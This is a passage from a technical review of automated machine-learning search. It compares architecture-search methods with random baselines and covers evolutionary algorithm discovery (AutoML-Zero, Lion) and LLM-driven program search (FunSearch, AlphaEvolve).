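The small reported budgets also omit some of the computation. Results from weight sharing depend on the random initialization, so DARTS ran four searches and chose among the results. Li and Talwalkar found that 100 epochs of training didn't rank those four reliably and used 600, which brought the total for one DARTS result to 10 GPU-days. The half a GPU-day reported for ENAS covers a single search. When DARTS reran ENAS, the rerun took 6 GPU-days and reached a test error of 2.91%. None of these figures includes the effort that went into tuning the methods themselves.

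### Random networks as a yardstick

A better test keeps the space and the training recipe fixed and replaces the search method with random choice. Researchers have done this in two ways. Random search samples networks independently from the space and keeps the best one. Random sampling, in this literature, means the average result across networks in the space, with no selection.

Zoph and Le compared reinforcement learning with random search on the Penn Treebank and found that reinforcement learning did better. The NASNet team repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with equal resources. After 20 epochs of training, the best network from reinforcement learning was over 1 percentage point more accurate than the best from random search, and the averages of the top 5 and top 25 were also higher. The team still called random search only slightly worse. They noted that the gap was smaller than in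 Zoph and Le's 2016 work and took this as a sign that they had built the search space well. The lead at 20 epochs may also shrink by the end of training, because networks learn at different speeds.

The papers on methods that needed less compute had tested random search on very few networks. On CIFAR-10, the ENAS paper compared its result with one random network, and the DARTS paper compared its result with the best of 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a fair compute budget and tested two versions. The first used early stopping. It trained every network for one epoch, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and so on up to 300 epochs. It covered more than 700 networks in 9 GPU-days and averaged 3.03% error. The second trained a set of shared weights on randomly chosen sub-networks, used those weights to score thousands of random networks, and kept the best. It averaged 2.85%.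 Li and Talwalkar's own run of DARTS averaged 2.78%. DARTS's lead over random search was therefore 0.25 percentage points against the first version and 0.07 against the second, down from the published 0.53.

In Li and Talwalkar's experiments on the Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, better than the 55.9 from their run of DARTS (lower is better). Repeating the random search with new random seeds gave 56.5. Six runs on CIFAR-10 had error rates from 2.85% to 3.00%. The differences between runs of one method were about as large as the differences between methods, and most papers of the time reported a single run. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and none came with enough code, settings and seeds for an exact repeat.

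Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a baseline that is easier to beat, networks drawn at random without any search. They ran each search method ten times, trained each winner from scratch, and compared the average results with this baseline. The methods included NAO, which searches with a model trained to predict accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Penn Treebank perplexity (validation) |
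|---|---|---|
| One random network | 96.48% ± 0.18 | 60.13 ± 0.65 |
| ENAS | 96.76% ± 0.10 | 59.88 ± 1.92 |
| DARTS | 96.62% ± 0.23 | 60.61 ± 2.54 |
| NAO | 96.86% ± 0.17 | 61.99 ± 1.95 |

On the Penn Treebank, only ENAS beat random choice, and its lead was far smaller than its variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat random choice, and the leads of ENAS and NAO were statistically significant, but the largest lead was 0.38 percentage points, about a tenth of the errors.

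In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) widened the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight random networks and eight searched ones with the same recipe and computed the relative improvement, 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy. The searched networks were worse in 13 of the 40 cases. The relative improvement ranged from −3.44% to +2.87%, and the best gain on CIFAR-10, where researchers had tuned the methods, was 0.69 percentage points.

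They then trained the same eight random networks from the DARTS space, varying only the training recipe. Networks trained with the most elaborate recipe scored over 3 points higher than those trained with the plainest. With the elaborate recipe, the best of the eight reached 98.15%, within 0.25 points of the record at the time.

### Tables of every network in a space

All of these comparisons take a lot of compute to repeat, and a researcher who can't train every network in a space never learns which one was best. The NAS-Bench tables address both problems. For NAS-Bench-101, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained all 423,624 distinct cells in a small space and published the results. Researchers can now look up accuracies instead of training networks, so they can repeat a search hundreds of times with very little compute and measure how far each winner falls short of the best network in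 the space. NAS-Bench-201 does the same for 15,625 cells on three image datasets. NAS-Bench-301 covers the DARTS space, which is too large to train in full, with a model that predicts accuracy from a sample of trained networks.

Yu and colleagues used the first of these tables to test whether the search methods did poorly only because every network in the space was good, leaving nothing to find. The table showed which networks were best, and ENAS, DARTS and NAO did not find them, so the methods were partly responsible for the poor results.

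The tables cover hand-picked search spaces small enough to list or model, so a method that succeeds on them may not succeed in a larger, less carefully chosen space.

### Why a good space flattens the returns early

When candidates are sampled independently, doubling their number has a one-half chance of improving on the best so far, whatever the search space, because the best of 2,000 draws is equally likely to be in the first thousand or the second. The space determines the size of the improvement, through the standard deviation of its scores. Removing bad options from the space raises the average score and shrinks the standard deviation.

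The table compares two invented search spaces. Candidates in the broad space have an average accuracy of 94% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, while those in the curated space average 97% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Each entry is the expected accuracy of the best candidate, ignoring selection noise.

| Candidates | Broad space | Curated space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 97.0% |
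| 8 | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| 64 | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| 512 | 97.6% | 97.6% |

One random network from the curated space is as good as the best of about 100 from the broad space. The designers did that much searching in advance, by hand or from the literature, and the search budget doesn't include that work. Search in the curated space levels off almost immediately, but its result is better than the broad search's at every budget up to several hundred candidates, so a flat curve doesn't mean the space was badly chosen. At larger budgets, the broad search finds better networks because the best networks in its space are further above the average.

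Results for the DARTS space look much like those in the curated column. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from it and found an average accuracy of 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The worst reached 96.18% and the best 97.56%, slightly below the 97.7% expected from a normal distribution. A perfect search over those 214 would beat a random pick by half a point on average. That overstates the gain, because retraining a network with another random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average.

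The quality of the search space seems to come mostly from the choices people fixed before the search. Yang and colleagues replaced the DARTS operations with a deliberately poor set, including plain 11-by-11 filters, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points. The number of stacked cells, which people set by hand, had a much larger effect. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) notes that the strong random baselines drew from spaces already known to contain good networks.

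Search has more to offer in larger spaces that experts have restricted less. When Real and colleagues enlarged the NASNet space with more operations and more blocks in a set of small experiments, evolution's lead over reinforcement learning was clearest in the largest version. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) compared weight-sharing search with random search on progressively larger spaces for ImageNet classification and object detection. The random baseline consisted of 15 to 30 fully trained networks, all within a millisecond of the target running speed, and used about as much compute as one weight-sharing search. The results varied with the problem, but weight-sharing search was substantially better on some large, realistic tasks. Yang and colleagues recommended building spaces that can produce both good and bad networks, since search can't find designs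 very different from those experts already trust if the space contains only those.

### Weak rankings under weight sharing

A search can reliably choose the better of two networks only if its evaluator can distinguish them. Researchers measure how well an evaluator does this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same networks. Tau is 1 when the rankings agree on the order of every pair, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, as expected of unrelated rankings, and −1 when they agree on none.

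Yu and colleagues built a space of 32 recurrent cells and trained each one ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then ranked the same cells using shared weights. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.004, so the shared weights gave essentially no indication of which cell was better. For image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, tau was 0.195, which means that shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order. When Yu and colleagues trained candidates in that space individually, the searches beat random choice by a significant margin.

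Weight sharing causes this problem because training adjusts one set of weights for hundreds of thousands of networks in turn, producing a compromise that suits none of them well. A candidate's score then depends on how well the shared weights happen to fit it, as well as on its design.

Full training also ranks networks imperfectly. Yang and colleagues trained 32 networks from the DARTS space twice, with different seeds, and the two rankings had a tau of 0.48, meaning about 74% of pairs were in the same order. In a space this narrow, no evaluator that trains each network once can do much better. The final networks are also larger than those evaluated during the search, and changing the number of cells moved some networks by up to 18 places out of 32.

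Training each network briefly on its own preserved the ranking better in at least one case. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), which searched for networks that label every pixel of a picture, compared scores from the search with scores after longer training. Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, was 0.90 for 20 random networks and 0.73 for 20 that a trained controller had proposed. With only 20 networks in each group, the difference could be chance, but it fits the tendency of evaluators to become less reliable as the search closes in on good designs, when accuracy matters most. The proposed networks were presumably more alike, and similar networks are harder to rank.

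Evidence on how weight sharing affects search results is mixed. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) measured regret, the gap between the network a search picks and the best one available, on several spaces. Searches with shared weights sometimes beat random search, but inconsistently, and the average gain was poor. Evolution with individually trained networks was more reliable, even under tight time limits. *NASI* (2021) scored networks before any training and reported competitive accuracy in the DARTS space with very little search compute. Random networks are also competitive in that space, so this result is weak evidence that the scores are informative.

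*Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (2023) recommends comparing every new method with random search. It also recommends local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to the best network found so far, as a strong baseline on both small and large search spaces.

### What later practice kept

Few practitioners now build networks from the exact cells these searches produced. The designs that spread were smaller parts, or networks whose structure people had mostly fixed before the search.

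The most widely used result of architecture search is probably an activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to each number between layers. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched combinations of elementary functions and chose x · sigmoid(βx), which they named Swish. Replacing the usual function with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points in a small NASNet and 0.6 points in a hand-designed network. With β = 1, Swish is the sigmoid linear unit, or SiLU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had described in 2016. People had already found the function, but the search provided broad evidence that it was worth using. A gated layer based on it later became common in large language models, including Meta's LLaMA.

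EfficientNet (Tan and Le, 2019) combined automated search with a hand-designed scaling rule. The search chose a small network from a space built around the inverted bottleneck, a block that people had designed for phones. Tan and Le then increased the network's depth, width and input image size together, in fixed proportions found with a small grid search. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a giant AmoebaNet with 8.4 times as many parameters. EfficientNet became a standard choice for image tasks, though hand-designed families such as RegNet and ConvNeXt later rivaled it.

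For language, So, Liang and Le started evolution from the Transformer, the hand-designed network behind most language models, rather than from random designs. Their Evolved Transformer (2019) matched a large Transformer's translation quality with 37.6% fewer parameters. Primer (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched over the low-level operations that make up a Transformer program. Most of its benefit came from two simple changes, squaring the output of the activation function and adding a small convolution inside the attention layers. Its designers reported a fourfold cut in training compute for a model with 500 million parameters. Neither design replaced the ordinary Transformer as a whole. Starting from the Transformer also meant that the search kept most of what people had already worked out.

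The older searches also rediscovered known ideas. Zoph and Le's 15-layer network made heavy use of one-step skip connections, as residual networks do, and removing all of its skip connections raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%. Their recurrent cell resembled the LSTM in its first few steps. Real and colleagues found that evolution favoured cells with many branches joining at the output, and they confirmed that accuracy rises with the number of branches. The ResNeXt paper had already reported this for a hand-built network. The agreement is reassuring about the searches, but part of their computation went into confirming published results.

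### Language models as the designers

Recent work uses language models, which have learned from that literature in training, to propose networks. *PhaseNAS* (2025) uses two of them. A small model generates varied designs until one passes a set score, and a larger model then refines the most promising ones using their results. The search stops at a second threshold. People still define the space, since the models must choose from preset groups of components, match the sizes of neighbouring parts and stay within a limit on computation.

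*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) has a language model design part of the search space. The model writes a template with 10 to 20 slots and proposes four to eight alternatives for each, which allows between about a million and 10^18 networks. The search may evaluate at most 160 of them, compared with 20,000 for NASNet. Evolution starts from a population of 16: the model's preferred design, five copies of it with one slot changed, five with two slots changed, and five random networks. At the end of a phase, the eight best networks get full training.

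A budget of 160 is sensible if the language model's template works like a curated space, where most networks are good and a wider search would gain little. But then a random network from the template should also do well, and most of the performance comes from the template. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* includes a control in which all 16 starting networks are drawn at random. Li and Talwalkar, and Yu and colleagues, applied the same test to older methods. It matters more here because the language model may have been trained on text about the benchmark's best networks.

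The stopping rule, which ends a phase after 64 successful evaluations in a row without an improvement, illustrates the flattening. If the candidates were independent draws, the best of the first n would remain the best through the next 64 with probability n / (n + 64). That is 20% after 16 candidates, 50% after 64 and 60% after 96. A purely random search would often stop well short of its 160 evaluations, without having come near the best network in the space.

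## Choosing between random sampling and evolution: AutoML-Zero and later algorithm searches

In the cell spaces of architecture search, random networks did almost as well as searched ones because people had already filled those spaces with good designs. A search that starts from elementary mathematics doesn't have that advantage. The two cases differ in the density of good candidates, meaning the share of random draws from the search space that meet a set standard. If one draw in ten is good enough, 30 draws will almost certainly include a good one, and the search method hardly matters. But if only one in a trillion is good enough, most random searches will find nothing.

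AutoML-Zero, a 2020 search over whole learning algorithms, measured the density of good algorithms in its search space and compared evolution with random search as that density fell.

### Programs made of school mathematics

An AutoML-Zero program has three functions that share a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values. Predict reads one example and outputs a prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory. To score a program, the evaluator runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on validation examples. The score is the median result over several tasks.

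A linear model trained by gradient descent fits easily into this form. Predict multiplies the example by a vector of weights. Learn needs four instructions: subtract the prediction from the correct answer, multiply the difference by a learning rate, multiply the example by the result, and add that product to the weights.

Real and colleagues chose the 65 operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list has no operation for taking derivatives, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to compute the gradient with ordinary arithmetic.

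Evolution changes a program in one of three equally likely ways: it adds or removes an instruction, rewrites every instruction in one function at random, or changes one argument of one instruction. Removal is twice as likely as addition, which keeps programs short. Each cycle deletes the oldest program whatever its score, so the lineage of a program that scored well by luck eventually dies out unless its descendants also score well.

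### Making each evaluation fast

The ten classes of CIFAR-10 form 45 pairs, and each search task was to tell the two classes of one pair apart. Random matrices compressed each photograph from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, and using 100 matrices per pair gave 4,500 tasks. Real and colleagues searched on 36 of the pairs and used the other nine to choose among finished runs. Half of the search processes used handwritten digits instead of photographs, which improved the results on photographs.

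Many mutations change a program's text without changing what it computes. The evaluator therefore trained each new program for ten steps, tested it on ten validation examples, and turned the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the new one received that program's score. This quadrupled the speed. A second technique, called hurdles, stopped training any program whose accuracy fell below the 75th percentile of the population, which increased the speed another fivefold. The evaluator also dropped programs that produced infinite values or ran more than four times as long as a plain neural network.

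The search depended on these devices to work at all. In a test with 1,000 processes, none of 30 basic runs produced a program better than a small neural network. With the devices, the digit tasks and the exchange of programs between processes, 53% of runs produced one.

The 20 largest experiments each used 10,000 CPU cores for five days, which is 50,000 core-days per experiment and about a million in total. Real and colleagues report a speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, but no total number of programs. At that speed, one experiment would cover 9 to 43 trillion programs, including duplicates and those stopped early. The true number was probably well below that, because a third of the processes worked with 256 numbers per photograph, which makes each program take much longer to run.

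### Evolution's lead as good programs get rarer

To compare evolution with random search, Real and colleagues used a much easier problem. Each example was eight random numbers, and a hidden linear formula produced the answer. A program was acceptable if its error was lower than that of a linear model trained by gradient descent. Random search found one acceptable program in every 10 million.

Evolution received the same total number of evaluations as random search, split into small runs of 10,000 programs, and was five times as efficient. This implies that about one run in 200 succeeded. The comparison slightly favours random search because Real and colleagues counted at most one success per evolutionary run.

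AutoML-Zero repeated the comparison between random search and evolution on four versions of the regression problem. In some, the search had to find only the Learn function, and in others the whole program. Evolution's lead grew as acceptable programs became rarer, down to one in 10^12. On nonlinear data, only evolution found a solution.

Even these low densities are for a simplified space. The team fixed each function's length to that of a known solution and allowed only the operations a solution needs. In one version, Learn could use five operations, while the full search on photographs allowed 58. If a solution needs four particular operations, the longer list alone makes it (58/5)^4, or about 18,000, times rarer.

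Evolution does better in such spaces because it can build on partial solutions. A program that learns poorly still scores higher than one that never learns, so it becomes a parent, and a later mutation can improve it. Suppose a solution has three parts, each of which appears in one random program in a thousand. Random search needs about a billion programs to find all three together, while a search that can recognise and keep each part needs about 3,000. Real programs don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why evolution's lead over random search grows as problems get harder.

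### The methods it rediscovered

For nonlinear data, a small "teacher" neural network with random weights generated the correct answers. When the evaluator used a single task, evolution found the teacher's prediction function and wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants, so the program solved only that task. When it used 100 tasks, each from a different teacher, no fixed weights could fit them all. Evolution then also produced code for backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, so the program could learn the weights for each task.

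The experiments on photographs started from empty programs and the long list of operations. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a two-layer neural network on the nine held-out pairs of classes. After tuning, the best program reached 84.06% on full-size photographs, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. Real and colleagues then removed four features one by one to see which mattered.

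| Feature of the best program | Accuracy lost without it (points) |
|---|---|
| Summing the weights from all training steps for use in prediction | 4.11 |
| Multiplying inputs by one another | 1.46 |
| Rescaling each gradient to length one | 1.20 |
| Adding random noise to the input | 0.16 |

People had already published versions of all four. The result is also modest for image classification, since the search space could not express convolutions, which every strong CIFAR-10 network of the time used.

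In a third set of experiments, evolution started from the working two-layer network and had to adapt it to one of three difficulties. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known remedy for small datasets, compared with none of 30 runs with 800 examples. With only ten passes through the data, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 with 100 passes. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, and Real and colleagues say they don't know why.

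### What the designers supplied

The search was not entirely "from scratch". For the photograph experiments, people set the number of memory slots (8 for numbers, 14 for vectors, 3 for matrices), the maximum length of each function, and the operations it could use. They also chose the function that turned the output into a probability. Programs could see only one example at a time, which ruled out batch normalisation, a standard technique that compares examples with one another.

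People also had to revise the programs that the search found. Some programs computed their learning rate from another quantity that happened to have the right size on small tasks, so they failed on full-size photographs. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by reading the code, replace them with constants, and tune those constants by random search, and they call this analysis time-consuming.

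### More processes, or more separate searches

Real and colleagues also ran a restricted version of the search at three sizes, 100 times each. Every process did the same amount of work, so the total compute grew with the number of processes.

| Processes | Average accuracy of the winner | Runs that beat a linear model | Runs that beat a small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 3% | 0% |
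| 10 | 69.3% | 23% | 3% |
| 100 | 70.7% | 59% | 11% |

The returns had not begun to flatten, as the second tenfold increase added 1.4 points and the first added 0.9. In the architecture searches, by contrast, thousands of GPU-days added a few tenths of a point.

However, the table does not show that one large search is the best use of 100 processes. If a 10-process run beats the linear model 23% of the time, ten separate runs would include at least one success 93% of the time. A single 100-process run does the same total work but succeeds 59% of the time, perhaps because exchanging programs made the populations too similar or because selecting by search score produced the wrong winner. Separate runs would be better only if testing on fresh tasks could identify the best of the ten winners.

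### Lion: evolving an optimizer from AdamW

AutoML-Zero showed that evolution could rediscover known methods on toy problems. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a new optimizer that would work on large models. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

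The candidates were programs that take the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two memory variables as inputs, so a new optimizer could not need more memory than AdamW. Programs could be of any length and use 45 common mathematical functions. To test how common good programs were, the team scored 2 million random ones on a small task. The best was still much worse than AdamW.

So "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" used evolution with a warm start. All 1,000 programs in the first population were copies of AdamW, and mutations inserted, deleted or modified one statement at a time. Each evaluation trained a tiny image or language model, which took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2, a Google processor for machine learning. One search used 100 of these chips for 72 hours and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. About 89% computed the same thing as an earlier program, so the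 search evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000.

Results varied widely between runs, and each run stopped improving after about 300,000 programs. Chen and colleagues therefore ran five searches from AdamW, then started another round from the best program found, which brought further gains. The searches used about 3,000 TPU-days in total. They also ran two baselines with four times as much compute, one that sampled random programs and one that changed only the constants in AdamW. Evolution was clearly better than both, so the gain came from changes to the algorithm's structure as well as from tuning.

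### From toy tasks to large models

The models that Chen and colleagues cared about took more than 10,000 times as much computation as the toy tasks, so the team tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the toy ones went on to one a hundred times larger, and so on.

The funnel also showed a second reason why returns flatten. Partway through a search, scores on the toy task kept rising while scores on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. The programs had begun to exploit peculiarities of the toy task, which Chen and colleagues call meta-overfitting. This started early in half of 50 runs and much later in a few, which tended to produce better optimizers. Extending a run that overfit early would have worsened performance on the larger task, even though the search space still held good programs.

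The chosen program contained lines that did nothing and others that barely mattered. Software removed the first kind. People removed the rest, including an inverse sine and a hyperbolic cosine, and rearranged what remained. One step divided a variable by the square root of its own square, which leaves only its sign. The simplified result is Lion, short for evolved sign momentum. With g for the gradient, m for the running average, w for the weights, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of weight decay, each step computes:

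1. c = 0.9m + 0.1g
2. w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)
3. m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. It stores one running average, while AdamW stores two. In one case, training an image model took 8 chips with Lion and at least 16 with AdamW.

### Lion's record

In Chen and colleagues' own tests, ViT-B/16, an image Transformer with 87 million parameters, reached 77.44% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.48% with AdamW. Lion's lead shrank to 0.65 points with strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, and was 0.11 points on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. Lion did best with large batches, where each step averages over many examples, and they expect it to do no better than AdamW with batches under 64.

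In their largest language experiments, with models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. They suggest that optimizers matter less when the dataset is huge and of high quality. Models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on question-answering tasks, but the researchers consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure.

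In an independent test, *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour, Key and colleagues trained the language models BERT and T5 with fixed compute budgets to compare several methods that promised faster training. Lion's gains vanished against a baseline whose learning rate had fully decayed by the end of the budget. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' own language results, and it suggests that some of the gain reported for a new optimizer can depend on how carefully researchers tuned the old one.

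The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that Lion's abrupt switch between plus and minus can stop some models from converging, and describes a variant, RLion, that replaces the sign with a smooth curve. It also reports that Google uses Lion in its model for predicting ad clicks. However, Lion did not replace AdamW as the default optimizer.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolved optimizer with sign-based updates, which it combines with the adaptive terms of Adam, AdamW's predecessor. The paper presents the agreement with Lion as convergent evidence. This evidence is fairly weak because Lion was already published, and the designers of the later search may have had sign updates in mind when they chose its building blocks. Training runs during the search also lasted only 500 steps, and the paper says the optimizer's low momentum settings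 may particularly suit short runs.

### Searching for a reinforcement learning rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. The learning algorithm is an update rule that specifies what the agent should predict and how it should change after each experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, had already set out to discover both parts of the rule automatically.

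Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a larger search in *disco rl*, the project page for an article in *Nature*. Their candidate is a neural network, the meta-network, that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss, which the agent tries to reduce. The agent also makes extra predictions with no fixed meaning, and the meta-network determines what they come to represent. A meta-network with random weights is a random update rule.

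The search then runs as follows:

1. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and all of them use the same meta-network.
2. The system measures how well the agents perform and calculates a meta-gradient, the direction in which to adjust the meta-network's weights so that agents would perform better.
3. The meta-network's weights move in that direction, and the agents continue learning with the new rule.

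This search is wide, but its hundreds of agents all test a single candidate. Adding agents gives a broader and less noisy estimate of where to go next, and the improvement comes from the number of successive adjustments.

Oh and colleagues learned the first rule, Disco57, from a standard set of 57 Atari games. They tested it without further adjustment on two other groups of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30, then added those groups to the training set and learned a second rule, Disco103. They also tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had been trained on. They report that the discovered rules match or beat existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks, and that the rules improve with the number, variety and difficulty of the training environments and with the total amount of experience. In Lion's search, by contrast, programs overfitted a small task, so broader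 training environments may be a more reliable use of compute than testing more candidates on a narrow evaluator.

It is hard to know how much of this success comes from the meta-gradient. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point to a severe lack of comparisons between different ways of learning such rules. People also can't simplify a meta-network the way they simplified Lion, an evolved program that they could read, strip of useless lines and write down in three steps.

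### Using density to choose a method

Before running a wide search, a researcher can test a random sample of candidates to estimate the density d, the fraction that meet the required standard. By the same formula as for pass-or-fail attempts, a 95% chance of finding at least one good candidate takes about 3/d draws. If the budget covers that many, independent sampling will probably succeed, and all the draws can run in parallel. If the budget falls far short, widening the search without adapting to earlier results will mostly produce more failures.

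The table applies this rule to the searches above. The first row assumes normally distributed accuracy, with the average and spread that Yang and colleagues measured for cells in the DARTS space. The AutoML-Zero rows assume 10,000 programs per second on each core.

| Search | Standard | Density | Draws for a 95% chance | Cost of those draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS cells | 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | About 12% | 24 | 24 full trainings |
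| AutoML-Zero, linear data | Beat a linear model | 1 in 10^7 | 30 million | 50 minutes on one core |
| AutoML-Zero, rarest regression case | Beat the hand-designed reference | 1 in 10^12 | 3 trillion | About 10 core-years |
| Lion | Beat AdamW | None in 2 million | Over 3 million if the density is below 1 in a million | Over 42,000 TPU-days |

Whether random search is practical depends on both the density and the compute each evaluation takes. At a density of one in 10 million, random search would solve the linear problem in under an hour. With 10,000 cores, even the rarest regression case would take about eight hours, although evolution would need far fewer programs. Lion's density might be much higher than that, but random search would still be impractical because 3 million evaluations of 20 minutes each would use 14 times as much compute as the whole evolutionary search.

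Finding no good candidate in n random draws shows only that the density of good candidates is probably below 3/n. For Lion, 2 million failures put it below about 1.5 in a million, but it could be a billion times lower. The density also depends on the standard for a good candidate. In the DARTS space, raising the required accuracy from 97.3% to 97.7% cuts the estimated density from 12% to about 0.2% and increases the number of random draws needed from 24 to more than 1,500. Measuring the density at several lower standards shows how fast it falls, but extending that trend to a much higher standard is guesswork.

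A low density also doesn't guarantee that evolution will work. Evolution needs near misses that score better than complete failures, and mutations that can improve them. A second small test can check for both by mutating each of the best few candidates from the random sample a few hundred times and counting the improvements. If there are none, evolution is likely to do little better than random sampling, and the budget would be better used on a smaller search space, a more informative score, or a search that starts from a known algorithm, as Chen and colleagues did with AdamW.

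## Using a language model to propose programs: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion changed programs at random, and many of the new programs computed the same thing as earlier ones. A language model trained on large amounts of code can instead propose changes that a programmer might try. Each proposal takes far more compute than a random mutation, so the method makes sense only if a much larger share of the proposals are worth testing. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

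### The loop

FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct vectors add up to zero modulo 3. The goal is to find the largest cap set for each n, but mathematicians know its exact size only up to n = 6. It is easy to check whether a set is valid but hard to find a large one.

A FunSearch run on this problem works as follows:

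1. A person writes the evaluator, which checks that a set is valid and returns its size, and a starting program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote most of the program by hand. It begins with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns priorities, which at first gives every vector the same one.
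2. The system draws two earlier versions of that function from a database, favouring high scorers. It puts them in a prompt with the better one second, followed by the header of a third version, and the model writes the third.
3. An evaluator runs the new program. The system discards programs that crash, take too long or return an invalid set.
4. The remaining programs go into the database with their scores, and the loop repeats.

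FunSearch divides its database into separate populations called islands, which start from the same program and evolve independently. Every four hours, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island. This moves compute from searches that seem stuck to searches that start from better programs. Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same score on every test input and picks a group before picking a program, so that near-copies of one good program don't fill the prompts. It also favours shorter programs.

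AlphaEvolve keeps this loop but gives the model more information in its prompts, which can include equations, research papers, the output of earlier runs, and instructions that a language model wrote and that evolve alongside the programs. A person marks the parts of a codebase that may change, and the model replies with passages to find and their replacements. AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Flash, the faster model, widens the range of ideas, and Pro, the stronger one, adds insight.

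### Evaluation cascades and asynchronous workers

Evaluations can take far longer than model calls, so both systems try not to waste them. An evaluation cascade runs each new program on small or easy tests first, and on harder ones only if it does well. If a full evaluation takes 100 minutes and a one-minute test lets through one program in ten, the average program takes 11 minutes, and the same machines can test about nine times as many. The quick test may reject a program that would have done well on the full evaluation, as can the hurdles in AutoML-Zero.

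Both systems also run their workers asynchronously, so they don't wait for a whole generation of programs to finish. FunSearch typically used 15 samplers, which call the language model, and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. Each score enters the database as soon as it is ready, and each sampler uses whatever the database holds at that moment. This keeps the machines busy, but with 150 evaluations under way, a new proposal may be made without the results of up to 150 earlier ones. As more evaluations run in parallel, the proposals become closer to independent draws.

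### How often FunSearch reached its record

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, or about 2.9%. If that is the true rate, it would take about 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success and about 103 for a 95% chance. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%, so a 95% chance could take between about 40 and 300 runs.

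A related problem was to find a full-size admissible set in 12 dimensions, which is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. On this problem, 60% of runs succeeded, so three runs would give a 94% chance of at least one success. Repeating the whole search was essential for the first problem, but here it would help little after a few runs. In both cases the researchers could tell which runs had succeeded, because the size of a valid set can be computed exactly.

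FunSearch used about a million language-model samples, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the results didn't depend much on which model they used. They think of the model as a source of varied, working programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

Part of the progress came from people reading the programs. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like C^n, where C is a constant called the capacity. The 12-dimensional admissible set raised the best lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the program behind it treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. They restricted the search to sets with that kind of symmetry, and new runs in this much smaller space raised the bound to 2.2195 and then 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first. The bound is still far below the best upper bound, 2.756.

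FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. With 100,000 items whose sizes resembled those in real scheduling problems, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum. Best fit, a common simple rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, used 3.79% more than that minimum. On the smallest problems in an older benchmark, the gap was much smaller, with FunSearch's rule at 5.30% and best fit at 5.81%.

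### AlphaEvolve's results

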